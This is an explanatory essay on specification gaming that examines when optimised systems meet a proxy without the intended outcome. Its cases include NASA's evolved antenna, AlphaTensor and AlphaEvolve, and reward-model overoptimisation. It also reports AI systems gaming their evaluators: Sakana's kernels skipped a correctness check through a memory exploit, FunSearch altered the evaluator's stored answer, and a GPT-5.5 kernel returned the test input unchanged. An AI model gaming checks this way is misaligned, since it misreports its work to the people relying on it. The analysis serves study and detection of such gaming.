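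It would help to divide the permissive environments further by whether the trick would work outside the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it moved by pushing one leg into the other, which produced forces that don't exist in reality. If the simulation stands in for a real robot, the slide is gaming even by the loose standard of getting somewhere, because a real robot would stay where it was. A real six-legged robot could plausibly walk on its elbows, since that breaks no law of physics, though it might damage them.

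### Coordinates and camera images

The reward for the pushing task comes straight from the simulator, so it is never wrong about where the block is, but it ignores everything else, such as the position of the table. Designers can also choose the wrong coordinate, as they did with the flipped brick. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a similar case, in which Krcah (2008) bred creatures for jumping and scored them on the height of whichever of their blocks had started closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping.

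Judging from images avoids some of these failures because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, it is often easier to recognise whether an outcome has happened than to specify it in full. A person who watched the arm shove the table would notice the problem, even if she had never thought to mention the table in the specification.

But images can misrepresent what they are supposed to show. In 2017, researchers rewarded a simulated hand based on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and the hand learned to appear to grasp an object without actually grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

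Reasonable people can disagree about the arm that moved the table, because it did bring about the measured state. The hand's case is less dependent on the level of description, because the hand only looked as if it was holding the object, and nobody wanted that appearance for its own sake. The object wasn't in the hand and hadn't moved, and the agent hadn't learned to grasp.

The same thing can happen without a human judge. Singh (2019), also in *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a program trained on example images to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object wasn't on the marker. The examples of failure had included nothing like that arm movement. This is a single incident,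 so it doesn't show how often classifiers make such errors.

A reward based on the object's true coordinates would have caught that failure. Outside a simulator, however, designers have to estimate positions with cameras or other sensors, and any sensor can miss things. One hobbyist rewarded a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, for speed and penalised it whenever its bumper sensors registered a collision. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

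## The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft

When a score might be missing something, people can check the outcome with instruments that weren't used to produce the score. NASA did this with a small wire antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004) write in *Space Technology 5* that it looks "rather like a small tree made from a bent paper clip".

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a mission of three satellites, each weighing about 25 kilograms and about half a metre across. It tested new equipment and studied the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite had one antenna on its top deck and another on the bottom. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) report that three copies of their evolved antenna flew on the mission and were the first evolved hardware in space.

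### How a program evolves a wire

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random designs and scores each one. It keeps the better designs, makes new ones by combining and randomly changing them, and repeats this many times. Nothing in the procedure favours designs that resemble existing antennas.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two such algorithms. Each evolved a single arm and copied it three times around a vertical axis to make an antenna with four identical arms.

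In the first algorithm, a design is a short program. Its commands resemble those of LOGO, a language in which the user draws by steering a "turtle" around a screen. The command "forward" adds a piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and three "rotate" commands change the direction of the next piece. The program is a tree, and the wire branches wherever the tree does. The best program contained runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough, which did no harm because the algorithm scored only the resulting wire.

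The second algorithm didn't allow branches. It stored an arm as a list of coordinates, so an arm with four straight segments took 12 numbers.

### What the simulator scored

The algorithms scored the antennas on their gain, and the first one also scored their impedance match.

Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in one direction relative to that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. ST5's engineers expressed it in dBic, a logarithmic unit for circularly polarised waves. At 0 dBic the two signals are equally strong, at 3 dBic the real antenna's signal has twice the power, and at −5 dBic it has about a third. The mission required at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith, which here means straight out from the deck.

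Impedance match determines how much power gets into the antenna. If the match is imperfect, part of the wave bounces back where the cable meets the antenna and interferes with the arriving wave. The voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, is the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest, so 1 means no reflection. The mission required a VSWR below 1.2 when transmitting and below 1.5 when receiving. These limits keep the reflected power below about 1 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

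The first algorithm combined these measures into a fitness function, the formula that gives each design its score:

*F* = *vswr* × *gain* × *outlier*

Lower scores are better. The three factors are:

- *vswr*: the transmitting and receiving ratios multiplied together. A transmitting ratio above 1.15 or a receiving ratio above 1.25 has twice the excess added to it, and any ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1.
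- *gain*: 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, summed over roughly 800 directions.
- *outlier*: 1 plus 0.1 for each of those directions in which the gain isn't above zero.

The best possible score is therefore 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21, and any antenna that reaches all the targets gets it. Unlike the points in CoastRunners, this score has a limit. That probably helped, since an algorithm that keeps optimizing for more gain has more chances to find errors in the simulator.

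Lohn and colleagues also allowed for errors directly. They set the target at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to leave some margin. They scored each design several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness and counted only the worst result, so a design that worked only when somebody bent the wire perfectly would have scored badly.

The second algorithm's fitness function added up the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and ignored VSWR. In principle, an antenna could have scored perfectly while reflecting most of its power. But the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly once the team had built them, so this gap in the proxy doesn't seem to have led the search to a bad design.

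### From simulation to test chamber

According to a NASA announcement that SpaceNews carried, the initial design process took about 10 hours on 120 personal computers. Lohn said the software examined millions of designs. Nobody could have built and measured that many, so the team used a simulated score to choose a few for more demanding checks.

The first check was still a simulation. The algorithms had treated the satellite's deck as an infinite sheet of metal to save time. The team analysed the designs again with a sheet the size and shape of the real deck, which could have exposed an antenna that depended on metal beyond the deck's edges.

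The team then built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested the prototypes at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber designed to suppress radio reflections. These tests could reveal errors in the simulator. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid would have failed an equivalent test.

Lohn and colleagues call the branching antenna "100% compliant" with the performance requirements and say that chamber tests confirmed this. But they report that its measured VSWR was slightly too high. They blame a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would meet the limits with proper matching. They may well be right, but the published measurement didn't confirm the simulated result for VSWR, one of the two properties in the fitness function.

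The gain measured in the chamber also fell steeply within 20 degrees of the zenith. The researchers considered this acceptable because the satellites wouldn't need to communicate in those directions.

### NASA changes the orbit

ST5 was originally supposed to share a rocket into an orbit that reached about 35,000 kilometres, but no suitable launch became available. In March 2004 NASA approved a new plan to launch the satellites on a dedicated Pegasus rocket into a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 kilometres up. The ground station with the best view of them was now McMurdo in Antarctica, which had a 10-metre dish instead of the 34-metre dish in the original plan.

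The specification now also required a gain of at least −5 dBic between the zenith and 40 degrees. The first evolved antenna was already going through flight qualification, the tests NASA requires before launch, but it couldn't meet the new requirement. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that an antenna with four identical arms sends no signal toward the zenith, a gap called a null. The horizontal currents in opposite arms run in opposite directions, so their signals cancel straight overhead, and vertical currents send no signal along their own axis.

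If we apply the proxy-outcome test at this point and ignore the dates, we get an absurd result. The antenna had satisfied its fitness function but couldn't do what NASA now wanted, so we would have to classify it as gaming, even though only the orbit had changed.

The test therefore has to use the outcome people intended when they set the task. By that standard, the four-armed antenna was an unexpected success at its original task, assuming the VSWR explanation is right. If the engineers had entered it for the new task, it would have been an honest failure, because the revised fitness function penalised weak gain at the zenith. The test gives the false verdict when it combines the old proxy with the new outcome.

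NASA's contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna by hand, a quadrifilar helix with four wires wound in a spiral. Carlisle and colleagues report that it too had a sharp dip in gain at the zenith and wouldn't have worked acceptably with the smaller dish at McMurdo, though no one would say its designers had gamed the old specification.

Fixing the date lets someone excuse the robot arm that moved the table by saying that keeping the table still is a new requirement. To tell a changed goal from an unstated one, we can ask what the designers would have said beforehand. We know the answer for ST5 because the researchers had already said in print that weak gain near the zenith was acceptable. The designers of the brick task would hardly have called flipping the brick acceptable. In most cases nobody has recorded an answer, so we have to guess.

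The date also has to move when people set the task again. If the team had kept running the old fitness function after the orbit changed, while hoping for antennas that suited the new orbit, any resulting four-armed designs would have been gaming under the test.

### The second antenna

The team gave the new antenna a single arm, which avoided the null, and no branches, because branching wires had been hard to make precisely enough. The satellites would be spinning, so the team also replaced the *outlier* factor in the fitness function with one that rewarded even gain all the way around.

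Most directions now had a target gain of 2 dBic. An antenna lost 1 point for each decibel between the target and zero, and 3 points for each decibel below zero. A gain of 1 dBic in one of these directions lost 1 point, and a gain of −1 dBic lost 5, before weighting. At the receiving frequency, directions between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith had ten times the weight of those closer to it.

These weights don't fit well with the mission team's later description. In *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb say the antenna was meant to maximise gain towards the zenith. The formula put most weight on good gain lower in the sky, and at the zenith the antenna only needed to avoid being too weak. Even in a well-documented engineering project, people can describe the goal differently afterwards.

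The team evolved the new designs in less than a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that engineers built and tested two of them and that NASA approved one for the mission. Chamber measurements at Goddard confirmed that the approved antenna met the new requirements.

### Better than the helix?

Linden and colleagues compared the efficiency of pairs of antennas, meaning the share of the supplied power that they radiate as radio waves, on a model of the satellite with one antenna on each deck. Two helices had an efficiency of 38 percent, a helix and an evolved antenna 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent. With the same power, two evolved antennas would therefore radiate nearly two and a half times as much as two helices. Carlisle and colleagues also put the evolved antenna's efficiency above 90 percent. They say this is because it doesn't need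 a matching network, the extra circuit that connects the helix to its cable.

The 80 percent figure may not be for the antenna that flew, ST5-33-142-7, because the published measurements for the mixed pair list a different evolved antenna, ST5-104-33. The advantage over the helix is so large that the difference probably doesn't matter much.

The comparison of gain is less one-sided. The first evolved antenna had a gain of 2 to 4 decibels over a wider range of angles than the helix did. But the contractor had designed the helix to be strongest between about 75 and 90 degrees from the zenith, because the mission's managers had also issued a "desired" specification of 4 dBic at 90 degrees. The first algorithm's fitness function was not designed to reach the desired values.

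In an awards entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden say that the contractor's antenna, a helix, "did not meet the mission requirements" and that theirs did. This is true if the requirements are the written minimum. But according to the 2003 paper, the managers were willing to accept the helix because it came closer to the desired pattern. If we treat the written minimum as the proxy, the helix was a success that the proxy did not count.

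The team also described the first evolved antennas more favourably over time. In 2008 Lohn and colleagues called them "comparable in performance" to the helix, while Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, say that both "outperformed" it. Neither description affects whether this was specification gaming, since the task was to meet a specification rather than to outperform the helix.

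### Qualification and flight

The fitness function did not measure whether an antenna would survive a launch. NASA tested this by exposing the assembled satellites to vibration, shock, and heat and cold in a vacuum. It also checked them for electrical interference and stray magnetism, which could have spoiled the scientific measurements. An antenna with excellent gain could still have failed these tests by snapping or by disturbing the equipment around it.

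A Pegasus rocket launched the satellites on 22 March 2006. Each carried one helix and one evolved antenna, on opposite decks. The chamber tests measured a real antenna, but only for the properties listed in the specification, so they couldn't reveal whether the engineers had forgotten to list one. Flight could, because the antennas then had to help the satellites exchange commands and data with the ground, which was the purpose of the specification.

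Carlisle and Webb report that the team used the evolved antennas extensively until the mission ended in June and that they "performed very well". They don't give separate flight measurements for the evolved antennas and the helix, so the evidence from orbit that the evolved antennas worked is stronger than the evidence that they outperformed the helix.

The antenna's strange shape was a reasonable cause for suspicion before anyone measured its performance. Designs that exploit a simulator often look strange, but so do good designs that nobody has thought of. *ECLIPSE* (2026), which presents a software library for evolving space hardware, lists "nonintuitive solutions that human designers may overlook" among the method's attractions. Once the antenna had worked in the chamber and in orbit, its resemblance to a paper clip was not evidence of gaming, just as the strangeness of Move 37 was not.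 An ordinary-looking antenna that scored 1.21 in the simulator and then failed in the chamber would have been a much better candidate for specification gaming.

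## Discovered algorithms and code that only measured fast

Algebra is enough to check a new method for multiplying matrices, whereas NASA needed a test chamber and a rocket to find out whether the evolved antenna worked. AI systems have discovered several such methods since 2022, and mathematicians have built on them. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said wrote programs up to a hundred times faster than the usual ones. Within days, outside users found that some of these programs only appeared to be fast.

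### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two 2 by 2 matrices *A* and *B*, the school method computes each of the four entries of the answer *C* as a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
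- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of *C* are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For c₁₂, multiplying out m₃ + m₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the school formula, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

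Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. It never swaps the order of *a* and *b*, so it still works if each entry is itself a matrix. Multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them, so for large blocks, saving one multiplication outweighs the extra additions. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using the method on both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method.

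### AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and the people who followed

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for faster methods of multiplying matrices of a given size by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that shows how far the method is from being correct. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts its contribution from the array. Once every number is zero, the method is correct for all matrices of that size.

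The agent loses one point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the best score. If the agent runs out of moves, it loses further points according to how much of the array remains. This penalty is designed to ensure that it can never gain by stalling.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers it didn't beat the previous best of 49, though it found more than 14,000 substantially different methods that matched it. It did better on some other sizes. Multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix takes 100 multiplications by the school method, and AlphaTensor reduced the previous best of 80 to 76.

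AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses language models to write and revise programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it found the first method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record that had stood since Strassen. The lectures add that the method also covers real numbers, which is true in the sense that every real number is a complex number. But a complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones, so for a single pair of real 4 by 4 matrices, the method could easily need more real multiplications than the 64 that the standard method uses.

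*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), by Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, fixed this in June of the same year. Its appendix demonstrates the technique on another algorithm that AlphaEvolve discovered, which multiplies a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix. A suitable change of coordinates turns that algorithm's complex coefficients into ordinary fractions without adding any multiplications.

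| Method for 4 by 4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Any numbers |
| Strassen, used twice (1969) | 49 | Any numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | No complex numbers needed |

Mathematicians have kept improving the 48-multiplication method in other respects. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller rounding errors, which the multiplication count doesn't measure.

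### Why the count is hard to fake

Checking a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices means multiplying it out to get 4,096 coefficients, one for each combination of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of *C*. For the method to be correct, 64 of the coefficients must be 1 and the others 0. This is tedious by hand but takes a computer almost no time, and the checker doesn't have to trust DeepMind or know how the system found the method.

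AlphaTensor's measured proxy is therefore very close to the intended outcome, at least if that outcome is a correct method with few multiplications. To game the proxy, the agent would have to find an incorrect method that the game accepts as correct. Rounding could in principle allow this, because a nearly correct method might look exact on a computer that keeps a limited number of digits. Fawzi and colleagues ruled this out by restricting the coefficients to a short list of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2.

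These systems can still find loopholes. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, warns that AlphaEvolve may find inputs that make an evaluator return falsely high scores. The guide advises users to test the winning programs afterwards on data that the system hasn't seen.

FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system of the same kind, led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. But Alex Novikov, a member of the FunSearch team, told Dharna and colleagues that the system also found where in memory the evaluator kept the correct answer, and changed that answer to make it easier to match. The discovery is still credible because anyone can check whether any three of the published points lie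 on a line.

### Fewer multiplications need not take less time

Most people who multiply matrices want the answer quickly, and for them the number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version of the record-breaking 48-multiplication method that also needs 204 other operations, such as additions, for a total of 252. The school method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, for a total of 112. For a single pair of 4 by 4 matrices of plain numbers, this version therefore does more than twice as much arithmetic as the school method.

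Whether the algorithm reduces the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the matrices. Suppose a program splits large matrices into 4 by 4 blocks and keeps splitting the blocks the same way down to single numbers. Based on the paper's figures, it would need about 16 percent more operations than the school method for 256 by 256 matrices, but about 13 percent fewer for 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. It would do better if it switched to the school method for the small blocks.

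Even the total number of operations doesn't determine the running time, because computers also spend time moving numbers in and out of memory. Many graphics processors also have special circuits that do the school method on small blocks extremely quickly. The 2026 paper explicitly claims no measured improvement in running time and leaves the experiments for later.

Theorists ask only how fast the work grows as the matrices become very large. With the school method it grows as the size to the power 3, with Strassen's method as the size to the power 2.81, and with the 48-multiplication method as the size to the power 2.79. The best proven bound on this exponent is much lower. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reduces it to 2.371177, a step about as large as most in the past 40 years. But Fawzi and colleagues point out that research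 on this exponent doesn't yield practical algorithms, so the method that scores best on this measure isn't useful in practice.

Under a literal reading of the proxy-outcome test, lowering the count without producing a faster program would be gaming if people wanted a faster program. That would be unfair to the mathematicians, who said they were reducing the count and did so.

AlphaTensor's designers treated speed as a separate goal in a second experiment. The agent still had to find a correct method first. The team then turned the method into a program, timed it on the target machine and subtracted the running time, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the score. They did this on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and on Google's TPU v2, a machine-learning chip, using 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, each divided into 16 blocks.

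The resulting methods ran 10 to 20 percent faster than the commonly used ones on the same hardware, according to the team's post on DeepMind's website, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022). They were also faster than Strassen's method applied twice, although they needed as many multiplications and more additions. The additions happened to be of a kind that Google's compiler could combine efficiently. Counting multiplications or additions would not have identified these methods as the better ones.

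Speed on one machine is also a narrow outcome. The methods AlphaTensor tuned for the graphics processor did less well on the TPU, and vice versa. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, described AlphaTensor's results overall as "more theoretical than practical at this point".

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Neural networks usually compute matrix products on a graphics processor, or GPU, using small programs called kernels. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, and few people can do it well. Most researchers avoid writing their own by using PyTorch, a library that includes kernels for common operations.

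In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA and then evolved the result to make it faster. Sakana claimed a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, as the technology site Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company published the kernels, so other people could run them.

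Readers tested Sakana's kernels at once. One user on X measured a threefold slowdown where there should have been a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana issued a correction the same week, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) preserves. The company thanked readers such as @main_horse for testing the kernels and admitted that the system had "found a way to 'cheat'". In a number of cases, a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check.

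A flaw in KernelBench, the set of 250 tasks on which Sakana had tested its system, shows one way that can happen. KernelBench runs the original PyTorch code, runs the new kernel immediately afterward, and compares their outputs. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that the new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the rest was already there. It would also be fast, because it had skipped most of the work.

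This is clearly gaming under the proxy-outcome test. The kernels recorded fast times and passed the check, but they didn't produce the whole answer sooner, which is what people wanted.

Surprise alone was no reason to reject Sakana's claim of a hundredfold speed-up over a well-tuned library on the day it was announced. AlphaEvolve's improvement on a 56-year-old record, a few months later, was also hard to believe. Testing distinguished the two results, because one could multiply out AlphaEvolve's method to confirm that it was right and run Sakana's kernels to find that some were wrong.

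Dharna and colleagues describe a discovery that looked even more like a bug. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments in a simulator. He wanted a complex form of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and was sure that the equipment he had allowed could produce it in at most nine dimensions. The program reported ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the result was correct. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about when he estimated the limit.

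### Measuring the speed-ups again

Sakana's researchers later examined the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had passed the checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

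The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 isn't an exact measure of how much of the gain was false, since the second average covers fewer tasks and a genuine speed-up on a task with a loophole would have been dropped too. On a stricter benchmark that the team built to test each kernel under several settings, their system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. On two simple tasks, though, the kernels lost performance when the researchers changed the input size.

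Another way to catch a false speed-up is to calculate how fast the hardware could possibly run the code. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this limit, together with a language model that reads the code and looks for tricks. On 59 KernelBench tasks, kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were on average 5.34 times as fast as PyTorch before this filtering and 2.85 times as fast afterwards. The physical limit alone caught few tricks, because most of them didn't make a kernel impossibly fast.

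The filter also removes programs that contain no new kernel and only combine PyTorch's existing ones cleverly. The researchers acknowledge that these programs work, but exclude them because they wanted to study how well models write kernels. Someone who just wants faster code would gladly use them. Including them raises the average for the smaller GPT-5-mini from 1.27 to 2.28 in one set-up, so the choice of intended outcome matters as much as the cheating does.

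The researchers also tried telling GPT-5-mini not to game the task. The number of attempts flagged as gaming fell in two of the four set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

The most thorough re-measurement is by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*. They gave seven language models the KernelBench tasks, took the fastest correct kernel from five tries at each task, and changed the evaluation in two ways.

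The first test was whether kernels still gave the right answer when the inputs were larger, smaller or negative. KernelBench uses random inputs between 0 and 1, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited on a task called ReLU. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone, so the correct output for these inputs was the input itself. GPT-5.5's kernel recognised the size of the test input and returned it unchanged, and KernelBench recorded a speed-up of 374 times.

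Second, they made PyTorch faster by switching on a setting that KernelBench had left off. The setting takes one line of code and lets recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices at slightly lower precision in special circuits. With it off in PyTorch, a kernel could seem impressive just by using those circuits.

| Kernels tested | Average speed-up before | Average speed-up after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
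| Sakana's newer system | 3.13× | 1.49× | Tasks with loopholes left out |
| GPT-5.2 with a special language for kernels | 5.34× | 2.85× | Gaming and library-only programs removed |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.43× | 0.88× | Faster PyTorch, more tests for correctness |

An average of 0.88 means that GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, and the other six models did worse. But GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 percent of the tasks, and the weakest model did so on about 40 percent. A programmer who kept only the faster kernels and used PyTorch for the other tasks would have faster code than with PyTorch alone.

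Most of the fall had nothing to do with cheating. The faster PyTorch alone affected 21.2 percent of the tasks, the additional tests alone 11.6 percent, and both together 2.4 percent. A kernel that used the special circuits gave correct answers and was faster than the PyTorch it was compared with, but not faster than the PyTorch people could already have used. This counts as gaming under the proxy-outcome test, as does the ReLU trick, although here a good programmer might have written the same kernel and the fault lies entirely with the benchmark.

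The choice of comparison can also hide real ability. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a lower-precision number format, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits anyway, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the tasks that chain several operations together. But they tested on only one type of GPU and didn't compare the kernels with PyTorch's own automatic optimiser, which would have been harder to beat on many of the larger tasks.

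A fast kernel is also useless if it doesn't fit in memory, and 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did.

Finally, the team checked the code of 453 kernels that still looked faster after both changes. Two language models read them all and agreed that six were suspicious, and the researchers confirmed that four of these were cheats the stricter evaluation had missed. When the models had to write those kernels again without seeing the test inputs, none of the four tricks still worked.

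## A language model tuned against a learned reward

Checking whether a chatbot's answer is helpful is harder than checking a kernel's output, which anyone can do by running the kernel. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and tune the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model's score is the measured proxy, and the intended outcome is an answer that people would actually judge to be good.

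Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) investigated how much a language model can be tuned against a learned reward before the reward stops being a good measure.

### A gold standard made of software

Answering that question with human judges would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers put a large reward model in their place. They treated its score as the truth and called it the "gold" score. The experiment went as follows:

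1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher score as better. They did this for 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxies.
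4. They optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and watched what happened to the gold score.

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the average gold score *R* followed these curves:

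- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The original model's average gold score is 0 on this scale. The parameter α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the losses build up. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

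The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at the best of 19 answers, a divergence of about 2, the gold score returns to zero at a divergence of about 8, or the best of about 8,100 answers. Between 19 and 8,100 answers, generating more makes the chosen one worse on average, but still better than an answer picked at random.

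Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. The researchers also tried a 6-billion-parameter language model. It gained less from the tuning because it started better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result doesn't fit the idea that more capable systems game more, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They warn that their models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

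Scores for a single question follow a much less regular pattern than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

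The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, and most people would disagree. The gold score is the goal only because Gao and colleagues chose to treat it as one, and they acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### A gap, a decline and an absence

The proxy-outcome test needs a point at which the outcome counts as achieved, and a gold score doesn't come with one. There are at least three candidates:

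- *The gold score matches what the proxy score promised.* Tuning fails this standard almost from the start, because the proxy score rises faster than the gold score. The difference is a gap.
- *The gold score is as good as it was with less tuning.* Tuning fails this standard as soon as it passes the peak. The fall is a decline.
- *The answers are better than the original model's.* Tuning fails this standard only when the gold score drops back to zero. At that point the outcome is absent.

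The proxy-outcome test checks whether the intended outcome is missing. A gap or a decline may be a warning, but neither implies that the outcome is missing. The outcome can also be missing without any decline. For example, the robot arm that flipped a brick had presumably never stacked one before, so learning to flip didn't make it worse at stacking.

### When the measure is only noisy

A gap between the measure and the goal can arise without any exploit. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms they identify behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.

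We can calculate the size of the gap in a simple case. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its true value plus an error, which is independent of the true value and follows the same distribution.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for what such an answer is worth. When value and error both average 0, it is

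expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1 here, so the answer is worth half its score, about 1.77.

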